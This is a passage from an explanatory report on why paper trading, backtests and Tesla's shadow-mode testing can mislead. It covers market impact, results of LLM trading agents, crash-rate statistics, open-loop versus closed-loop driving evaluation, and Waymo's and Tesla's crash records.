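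To demonstrate the problem, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day to enter the market, how long to stay in, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A statistical test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, because the test did not account for the other 8,799 combinations.

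Paper trading helps because nobody can fit a strategy to prices that don't exist yet. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later.

But paper trials are usually short. Picking the winner of a short paper trial can be even more misleading than picking the winner of a long backtest, because the formula divides by the square root of the test's length. If a firm paper trades ten worthless strategies for three months, the best should have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.1, twice the figure for a one-year backtest.

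Even with a single strategy, luck takes a long time to average out. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs nearly four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. Quantopian, a company that hosted trading algorithms written by its users and wanted to invest in the best, required at least six months of new data, a number its lead data scientist, Wiecki, called "rather arbitrary". After six months, the standard error of the measured Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so a worthless strategy can easily outperform a good one.

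*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 Quantopian algorithms, covering 2010 to 2015, with the algorithms' later results from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* reports that individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later results. Algorithms with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have lower ones afterward. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short, as would happen if users selected the versions with the best backtests.

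Some of the weakness of this relationship comes from noise in the later period. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio would have explained only about a seventh of the variation in their results over eight months. The Quantopian result is good evidence that backtests are poor at predicting which algorithms will do well, but it doesn't prove that all 888 were worthless.

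### What real orders cost

A simple backtest or paper account fills every order at the displayed price. A real buyer pays fees and usually pays the seller's asking price, which is slightly higher than what buyers are offering. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a trading system built on large language models. In that reproduction, the system's Sharpe ratio over one year and five stocks was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

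A large order also moves the price. Only so many shares are for sale at the displayed price, and once those are gone the buyer has to pay more. Big investors therefore split an order into many small ones, but the price still tends to rise while they buy and fall while they sell. This is called market impact, and for large orders it roughly follows a square-root rule:

market impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

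Q is the size of the whole order, V is the total amount traded in a day, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price change), and Y is a number near 1.

Suppose a stock has $50 million of trading a day and a daily volatility of 2%, and Y is 1. A $500,000 buy order is 1% of the daily volume, so it pushes the price up by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. The average extra cost per share is lower, because the early purchases happen before the price has moved much. If the price follows the square-root curve throughout, that average is two-thirds of the final move, or about 0.13%.

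Suppose a strategy earns 0.3% per trade on paper. The table includes the cost of market impact twice, once for buying and once for selling, on the assumption that the purchase's effect on the price has faded by the time of the sale.

| Size of order | Profit on paper | Cost of market impact | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $150 | $42 | $108 |
| $500,000 | $1,500 | $1,333 | $167 |
| $2,000,000 | $6,000 | $10,667 | −$4,667 |

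The paper profit grows in proportion to the order size, but quadrupling the order multiplies the cost by eight. In this example, the strategy earns the most with orders of about $281,000 and loses money on orders above about $630,000. In a paper account that ignores market impact, the largest possible order would look the most profitable.

A firm needs many trades to measure its own impact in a live trial, because the stock's ordinary movements make the impact hard to detect. If each order takes a day and the stock typically moves 2% in that time, the firm would need about 400 orders before an average impact of 0.2% was twice its standard error. It can instead estimate the cost from the square-root rule, though the accuracy of that estimate depends on how reliable the rule is.

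The best test so far of whether price impact grows with the square root of order size uses Tokyo Stock Exchange records that link orders to the traders who placed them. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined all the exchange's frequently traded stocks from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the power of order size that best predicts impact, which would be 0.5 if the square-root law were exact. Across 2,299 sets of stock records, the average was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias in their method. The differences between stocks were about as large as chance would produce, and the average for 1,293 individual traders was also close to 0.5.

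Other tests have had to work without traders' identities. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reconstructed large orders in Apple stock from 178 days of anonymous data. A square root fitted much better than a straight line. Vasaikar estimated Y at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, compared with the Tokyo average of 0.84. The study is by a single independent researcher and covers one stock, but it suggests that a firm can trust the shape of the rule more than any value of Y.

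*On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) describes the rule as well established for orders up to about a tenth of daily volume. How quickly a trader executes the order makes little difference to its price impact. Researchers still disagree about why the rule holds.

Part of that disagreement, over why prices rise after large purchases, matters for paper trading. If prices rise only because the buyers had good information, they would have risen anyway, and a paper trader with the same information would see the same rise. But if the buying itself pushes the price up, that push is missing from the paper record.

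Recent evidence supports the second explanation, at least in part. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) groups public trades into artificial large orders that no single investor had planned. The square-root rule still appeared in futures on a European stock index and in Paris stocks. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses the Tokyo data to argue that market impact is largely mechanical.

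The total gap between paper and real returns can be large for investment funds. Research Affiliates' *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return (Unabridged)* (2017) compared the paper returns of several well-known strategies with what US mutual funds earned from them between 1991 and 2016. Funds got half the paper return or less from "value" investing (buying stocks that are cheap relative to measures such as profits) and nothing from "momentum" (buying stocks that have recently risen). Research Affiliates is an investment firm, and its comparison includes managers' fees as well as trading costs. Patton and Weller (2018) developed an academic version of the same comparison using 4,267 mutual funds.

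### When other traders find the same strategy

A strategy can also stop working because others copy it. Finance journals have published many "predictors", characteristics of a company or its stock that seem to forecast returns. If a predictor's returns fall after publication, the original result may have been luck, or investors may have read the article and traded on it.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff separated these explanations in a 2016 study of 97 predictors. As CFA Institute (2016) explains, they compared each predictor's returns in the original researchers' data, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication. Before publication, most investors hadn't yet read about the predictor, so luck in the original data should account for most of any decline in that middle period.

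McLean and Pontiff found that the average return from stock-market predictors was 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. At those rates, a predictor that earned 1% a month in the original data would earn 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterward. They treated the 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias, because traders who discovered a predictor before publication may have caused some of the decline. They attributed the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications.

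The pattern across stocks supports this explanation. Fortune (2012) reported on an early version of the study, which covered 82 predictors and found a 35% decline after publication. The decline was especially steep for strategies that traded large, liquid stocks, which investors can buy and sell cheaply. If the original findings had only been luck, there would be less reason for the decline to depend on how easy the stocks were to trade.

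Paper trading uses live prices, which other people's trades affect, so its results can reflect competition that already exists but not the competition that begins when several firms go live. Suppose ten funds paper trade the same strategy, each planning to buy 1% of a stock's daily volume. With the numbers above, each expects to move the price by 0.2%. If they all buy on the same day and their purchases act like one large order, they move it by 0.63%.

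Paper trials of AI trading agents may be especially likely to miss the effect of trades on the market, because many of the agents use the same model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues studied 3,505 accounts in which copies of one model traded cryptocurrency with users' money, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). In one hour on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token. A paper trial of one agent would not have included the buying pressure from the other 1,543. People who change their behavior in response to a loan or exam system cause a similar problem, though usually more slowly.

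### What paper trading catches that a backtest misses

Backtests often use information that nobody had at the time. A company might report its January to March profit in May and correct it in August, while a database stores the corrected figure under March. A backtest could then trade in April on a number that did not exist until August. A paper trial run in April could not make this mistake because the figure would not be available yet. A subtler error is to use a stock's closing price to decide whether to buy and then assume the purchase was made at that same price, which is not normally possible.

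Language models add another version of this problem. A model's training text from 2025 may describe how a stock performed in 2024, so a backtest on 2024 prices can measure the model's recall as well as its ability to predict. Giving the model only news from before each trade does not remove what it learned in training.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading systems based on language models and found that none fully dealt with either problem. One system, FinCon, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so its choice of stocks depended partly on news from the test period. For another, FinMem, the researchers chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test. Xu and colleagues assessed what the studies reported and did not rerun them, so their review doesn't show how much the profits were overstated. Paper trading avoids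 the memory problem because it uses news published after the model was trained.

Paper trading also measures delay, which a simple backtest assumes to be zero. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI trading methods in a simulated account hosted by a cryptocurrency exchange. Conventional machine-learning methods took an average of 19 seconds from decision to completed trade. Simple methods built on language models took about three minutes, and more elaborate agents took nearly nine. Prices can move a lot in nine minutes, but the slower methods in this test did not have larger gaps between their backtest and paper-trading results.

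Delay has had clearer effects in simulation. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports an average return of 48.6% with ideal execution, 42.3% with more realistic costs and partly filled orders, and 33.0% with longer delays and tighter limits. Because the market was simulated, the size of the effect depends on the researchers' assumptions.

A paper trial can also reveal software faults, such as a data feed that stops at midnight or an order in a format the exchange rejects. It finds more of them the more closely the paper account resembles the real one. An account hosted by the exchange tests the connection and the order format, while a program the firm wrote itself may accept orders that the exchange would refuse. Live data don't prevent every timing error. Barton and colleagues had to withdraw an apparent trading advantage after tracing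 it to faulty timestamps.

### AI agents on paper and with real money

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they ran the same methods in a backtest, in paper trading and with real money over the same dates. They first backtested 32 methods on 2025 prices, chose 14 for paper trading from June to September 2026, and then traded four of the best with real money.

The first step shows that a good backtest is weak evidence of later profits. The eight machine-learning methods that advanced to paper trading had a median return of 36.0% in the 2025 backtest, but −9.8% on paper in 2026. The cost of orders was not the main reason, because the same eight methods had an even lower median return, −17.4%, in a backtest on the 2026 prices. A change in the market and luck in choosing the best performers from 2025 are more likely causes. The six other methods went from a median loss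 of 29.9% to a gain of 13.2%, in a period when Bitcoin rose by 30%.

The real-money trial ran for four weeks, from 24 August to 21 September. The table gives each method's return over those dates. Qwen is a language model, and the other three are conventional machine-learning methods.

| Method | Backtest | Paper | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
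| XGBoost | −3.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| Qwen | +6.2% | +10.1% | +3.7% |

Bitcoin gained 11.6% over the same four weeks, and none of the methods beat simply holding it. They did not beat it on paper either, even though the researchers had chosen them for their earlier paper results, so trading with real money did not cause this shortfall.

Three of the four methods did worse with real money than on paper, and the average difference was 2.8 percentage points. The gap between the intended price and the actual price was about six times as large in live trading, which is a plausible cause of the worse results. But a test of four methods over four weeks is too small to establish how much paper trading usually overstates profits. Paper results were closer than backtests to the live results, though only slightly closer for returns.

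*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes from a test with live prices but no real money that AI agents can trade profitably. In the Alpha Arena contest in autumn 2025, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency for about two weeks. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, four of them lost money, and the combined value of the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. The two tests used different agents, markets and dates, so comparing them doesn't show that trading with real money caused the worse results.

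In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models real money to bet on events such as elections and the weather. Over 57 days, the models lost between 16% and 31% on the Kalshi exchange, but only about 1% on average on Polymarket, where they started four weeks later. Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models on paper, but for only three days. Every paper order went through, but the live exchange often rejected orders because nobody wanted to take the other side. Assuming that every order will go through can be a worse error than using a slightly wrong price, since the bets that nobody will accept may be the ones that look most profitable.

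Barton and colleagues also followed a second group of agents, which traded mostly on paper from June to August 2026. The simulated account favored the agents in three ways. It filled orders of any size at the current price, ignored the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other, and closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The agents lost money even under these favorable conditions, which is strong evidence against their strategies, whereas a profit would have been weak evidence for them.

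Newer models have since overtaken all the ones used in these tests, so the results give little evidence of how well the best current models trade, though a more capable model would still need a buyer for everything it tried to sell.

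## Self-driving cars: Tesla's shadow mode and the problem of rare crashes

A paper trade doesn't affect the market, which matters little if the real order would have been small. A shadow trial of a self-driving system differs more from real operation, because a human driver chooses the car's path and therefore affects what its cameras see.

The most important failures are extremely rare. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death, so even a large trial may not include one. Tesla planned to solve this by running its software silently in customers' cars. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has the strongest published safety record, but that record comes from cars that were driving themselves.

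### What Tesla has used shadow mode for

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving. In the announcement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), Tesla promised to calibrate the system over millions of miles before switching it on, but did not mention "shadow mode". *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) includes the term in its account of that day's press call. Chief executive Elon Musk wanted the system, while running silently, to log when it might have avoided or caused an accident. He hoped this would eventually give regulators statistically significant evidence that the system saved lives.

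Three months earlier, Tesla had estimated that worldwide approval would take about 6 billion miles of driving. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes the company as saying its fleet was then driving just over 3 million miles a day. At that pace, 6 billion miles would have taken about five and a half years.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their autonomous miles and how often the system disengaged. Tesla had little to report, and its letter covering the year to December 2017 instead described hundreds of thousands of customers' cars running the technology in shadow mode, according to *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (Evans, 2018). For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12.2-mile demonstration drive. Electrek explains that Tesla did not have to report its shadow miles to the state, because a human was driving.

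By 2019, Tesla was also describing its fleet as a source of training data. At the company's investor day that year, Musk said that every mile trained the network, whether or not Autopilot (Tesla's driver-assistance system) was on, and dismissed the idea that rivals could make up for their smaller fleets with simulated miles, New Atlas reported. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the example of a network silently predicting when another car was about to cut in, with the cars sending back cases where it had been wrong. Shadow mode works very well for this kind of test because it is clear within seconds whether the other car has cut in.

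According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Karpathy said in a 2021 conference talk that Tesla's engineers had written 221 "triggers", or rules for when a car should save a clip. A trigger might fire when the camera and radar readings don't match, or when the car enters a tunnel. The team ran a new network in shadow mode, collected its mistakes, corrected the labels, added similar scenes to the training data and retrained it. After seven rounds of this, they had a million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours of driving.

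TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that the team compared the silent network with the old network, the radar and the human driver's behavior. If all four were wrong about a scene in the same way, there would be no disagreement, so the team would need another kind of trigger to find it. Karpathy doubted that software could write the triggers, because a person has to guess that something like a tunnel exit will be difficult.

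Tesla has published a fair amount about how it collects rare scenes, but it does not appear to have published the tally Musk described in 2016, of crashes the system in shadow mode would have avoided and those it would have caused.

### Dropping the radar

The most consequential decision Tesla has linked to this work was to remove the radar. Karpathy said vision had become a hundred times better than radar, and that radar was starting to add noise. InsideEVs explains that radar can mistake a manhole cover or an overpass for an obstacle. Dynamically Typed reports that the camera-only system had better precision and recall than the one combining cameras and radar. But Tesla measured precision and recall against labels it had made itself, using larger networks, radar and human reviewers, so errors in the labels could have affected the scores.

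Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America starting with May 2021 deliveries, according to Electrek. At first it limited automatic steering in these cars to 75 miles per hour and made them follow other cars at a greater distance, according to International Business Times' *Tesla Switches All Model 3 And Y Autopilot Systems To Optical Only*. These limits suggest that Tesla did not consider its shadow results sufficient evidence for every speed and following distance.

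Drivers soon complained of "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry after 354 complaints in nine months. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) estimated that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars. It later grew to 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's records.

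NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. In a typical incident, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows across it. The regulator found no collisions. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the move to cameras alone, but also that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage. Reports fell after software updates in early 2022, and there were only 19 in 2025.

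The slowdowns were real. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked for measurements from 148 clips that reviewers had already judged to be false alarms. It is harder to establish whether removing the radar caused them, because the software also changed, publicity encouraged owners to report, and there were more cars on the road every month. The best comparison would be between cars built just before and just after the switch, on the same roads and dates and with otherwise similar software. NHTSA also asked about cars from 2023 and 2024, but those had no radar either. Its published summaries do not compare false braking per mile with and without radar, so they make a causal link plausible but do not prove it.

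Shadow mode should be able to find phantom braking, because the silent system issues a braking command while the human keeps driving without incident. Tesla's triggers may have missed these cases, or its engineers may have seen them and accepted how often they occurred.

A second NHTSA inquiry concerns more serious harm, in crashes that occurred in glare, dust and other poor visibility while drivers were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla calculated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The inquiry was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID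 EA26002-01* (2026) sought more data.

The link to the radar is easier to believe here, because Tesla itself said in 2016 that radar could see through heavy rain, fog and dust. But without a comparison group, we can't tell from nine crashes how many a radar would have prevented. NHTSA thinks the true number of such crashes may be higher, because Tesla couldn't identify them all consistently with the gaps in its data and labels.

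### How many miles without a death are enough?

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. Its failure rate may still not be zero, so the question is how high it could plausibly be. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

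When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 333. The same calculation applies to miles driven if crashes occur independently and at a constant rate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the research institute RAND, applied this to self-driving cars. With human drivers, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, it would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles because they are more common.

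| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate, we should expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and the chance of having none is only 22%. Even a car ten times as safe as a human driver would fail about a quarter of the time. A more realistic test allows some deaths and compares the rates, but it takes longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose cars were 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement (a statistical power of 80%).

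The assumption that crashes are independent is also optimistic. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one fault can cause many crashes on the same foggy morning. Each update changes the system being tested, so strictly the count of miles starts again with every new version, unless the developer can show that the old miles are still relevant.

### Why shadow miles don't count in full

At 3 million miles a day, Tesla's 2016 fleet would have covered 275 million miles in about three months. If shadow miles were as informative as real ones, the company could have finished Kalra and Paddock's test by early 2017.

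They are not, because the silent system never crashes. It only disagrees with the driver, and someone then has to decide what the disagreement would have led to. Let s be the share of would-be fatal crashes that reviewers recognize. If they find none in n miles, the rule becomes:

upper bound on death rate ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

If reviewers recognize half of the crashes the system would have caused, each shadow mile counts as half a mile driven by the system, and the trial needs 550 million shadow miles. For some crashes, s, the share that reviewers recognize, is zero. If the system would have drifted into danger over half a minute, the human's steering prevents the dangerous situation from arising, so the log contains nothing to review.

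False alarms are also a problem. Suppose the system and the driver disagree noticeably once every 100 miles. In 275 million miles they would disagree 2.75 million times. If the system is as safe as a human, about three of those disagreements would have been fatal had it been driving. Reviewers who wrongly label one harmless disagreement in 10,000 as fatal will report about 275 deaths that would never have happened. Measuring how often the system agrees with the driver can't replace this review, for the same reasons as with bank models.

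Musk's planned tally is also weakened because crashes the system would have prevented are easier to recognize than crashes it would have caused. If a driver hits a stopped truck and the system had signaled for braking two seconds earlier, reviewers can see a real crash and a plausible way to have prevented it. But if the system would have hit a cyclist whom the driver passed safely, the log shows only an uneventful drive in which the system's steering angle differed slightly from the driver's. A tally based on what reviewers notice will therefore probably make the system look safer than it is.

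### Near misses and deliberately hard cases

Developers can reduce the miles they need by counting near misses. A common measure is time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 20 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If a car has one near miss every 1,000 miles, a trial of 100,000 miles will record about 100 of them, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%.

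But a rate of near misses only predicts crashes if we know how many near misses occur for each crash, and that ratio may differ between humans and software. A computer that brakes within a tenth of a second can follow another car more closely than a person can at the same risk. The measure also depends on the car detecting the obstacle. NHTSA's review of Tesla's records found additional low-visibility crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the data come from the car's own detections, a crash like that can happen with no near miss recorded beforehand.

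The other shortcut is to test difficult scenes far more often than they occur, then correct for it. For each type of scene:

crashes per mile = scenes per mile × chance of a crash in each scene

Suppose a self-driving car encounters a car stopped in strong sun glare once every 100,000 miles, and the candidate software hits it one time in 50. That is one crash every 5 million miles, so a developer would need about 15 million miles of ordinary driving for a 95% chance of seeing one. A simulator test of 1,000 such scenes should produce about 20. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations at the right moments. This let them estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

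A shadow fleet can help measure safety here, because its triggers can count how often each type of scene occurs. If the triggers miss two-thirds of the glare scenes, though, the estimated number of crashes in glare will be only a third of the true number. The method also leaves out any scene that nobody thought to include.

### How small errors grow

Shadow mode is an open-loop test: a human steers while the system's choices are only logged. If a system would steer half a degree too far to the right on a highway, the log shows the same tiny error in every frame, because the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane. If the system were steering at 65 miles per hour with the car pointing half a degree off course, the car would move sideways by about 25 centimeters a second and be a meter closer to the edge of the lane after four seconds. A good system detects and corrects this drift, but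 only a closed-loop test, in which the system steers, can show whether it does.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get for a system trained to copy a human. If the system makes T decisions in a row and errs with probability ε in situations the human would encounter, its expected number of errors in an open-loop test is ε × T.

When the system is in control, its first error may take it somewhere the human never went. It has no training for such places, so in the worst case it errs at every step from then on. If the first error comes at step t, that makes T − t + 1 errors in total. The chance that it comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected total is at most:

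ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2

The worst-case closed-loop total grows with the square of T. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions, an open-loop test of that length should find 0.06 errors on average, while the closed-loop total could be as high as 18. Over two minutes, the open-loop figure doubles to 0.12, but the worst case quadruples to 72.

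In most driving, errors are much easier to correct than in this worst case. If the system always gets back on course within ten decisions, each initial error leads to at most ten wrong decisions, and the total grows only in proportion to T. The bound is a reason to test how well a system recovers from errors, though it doesn't predict that every car will drift off the road.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The system drives, an expert records what they would have done in each situation it gets into, and the developers add those recorded actions to the training data. Pure shadow mode cannot produce this kind of data because the human is always driving. Supervised driving provides some of it, since a driver who takes over from FSD shows how to recover from a situation the software got into. However, the software then has to drive on public roads before it has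 learned to recover.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that closely match recorded driving also drive well. They trained many networks to steer from camera images, measured how closely each matched the recordings, and then let them drive in a simulator. The match was often a poor predictor of how well a network drove, and two networks with the same average error could perform very differently. Better scoring improved the predictions, particularly adding images from side-facing cameras, which resemble what a car sees when it has started to drift.

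Later work found that the two kinds of test can favor opposite designs. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared two planners, programs that choose a car's path. One scored 86 out of 100 in the open-loop test, which measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path, but only 54 when it drove in simulated traffic that reacted to it. The other scored 42 in the open-loop test and 92 in the simulated traffic. A planner can lose points in an open-loop test for changing lanes three seconds later than the human did, even if both choices are safe.

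The problem is worse when the recorded drives are easy. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li et al., 2024) examined nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives, about 74% of which is driving straight ahead. A simple network that used the car's current speed and motion, but no camera images, predicted the human driver's path about as well as far more elaborate systems. That network would be useless on a real road because it can't detect anything around the car.

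*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested full driving systems in a simulator on 220 short routes, each with a difficulty such as a sudden cut-in. A system called UniAD had an average path error of 0.73 meters, compared with 1.01 meters for DriveAdapter, but DriveAdapter completed about twice as many routes.

Researchers have since tried to get more out of recorded data without building a full simulation. NAVSIM, introduced by Dauner and colleagues in 2024, gives a planner the camera images from one real moment and asks for a four-second plan. It then moves the car along that plan while the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1:

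score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

NAVSIM gives zero to any plan that hits a pedestrian, however closely it matches the human driver's, and can give full marks to a plan that differs. It also leaves out scenes in which holding the same speed and direction did well. Its scores agreed with closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path did. But the other cars never react to the plan, and the planner never has to continue from the position its plan would have led to.

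*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addresses that second gap. Before the test, the method uses the recorded images to build a three-dimensional model of each scene, then generates views from nearby positions, angles and speeds. The planner plans first from the real images, then from the artificial ones. Results from the starting points closest to where its first plan ended count most, so the test measures whether a planner that drifts can recover.

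Across many planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. That is good enough to discard weak designs with little effort, but not to certify a car, partly because the closed-loop results also came from a simulator. A ranking of planners by average performance is also a poor guide to failures that happen once in 100 million miles.

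### The crash records of Waymo and Tesla

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
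| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. Waymo gets a clear result by combining fatal crashes with those that caused serious injuries. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these crashes, and Waymo had about three. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the RAND example. More data on human drivers would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from Waymo's small number of crashes.

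Waymo chose the human benchmark, and some of its choices affect the comparison. It raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers, so they represent all drivers on the road today, not just careful ones.

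An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal system for monitoring self-driving cars.

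Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its taxi service began in Austin in 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an Electrek estimate that the service had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January.

In July, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the 3/n rule, the rate of notable incidents could still have been as high as one every 127,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is one injury crash about every 308,000 miles. At that rate, a human driver would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

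The rule also requires the tester to define failure in advance. Tesla's cars had crashed at least six times while driving without a monitor by the end of June, according to Motorhead's (2026) count of NHTSA reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The total reached 24 by the end of September, over nearly 2 million miles.

That makes about 12 crashes per million miles, but this figure is not comparable to the human rate of 4.06 because companies must report even slight contact to NHTSA. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Motorhead's headline is therefore stronger than the count supports. The reports also include crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, adds eight crashes in the first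 two months of Tesla's newest taxi, but does not give the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

Waymo's crash data is strong evidence because its cars were in control, but data from driverless trips could not have justified the first one. Waymo describes the data as a check after launch and bases each launch on a separate safety review. Shadow mode was supposed to supply evidence before launch. Before it removed the monitors, Tesla could have published the crash rate that its shadow data predicted, to test that idea.

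## Bail and lending: outcomes that are never seen

When a human driver avoids a crash, the shadow log of a self-driving system contains no crash to review. Jailing defendants before trial leaves a similar gap in the evidence, because people in jail can't skip a court date and nobody learns which of them would have come back if released. Lenders likewise don't learn which of the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

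Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes ("labels") exist only for cases that the incumbent decided in a certain way. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the defendants judges release are not a random sample of all defendants. That makes it hard to tell whether a model would decide better than the judges.

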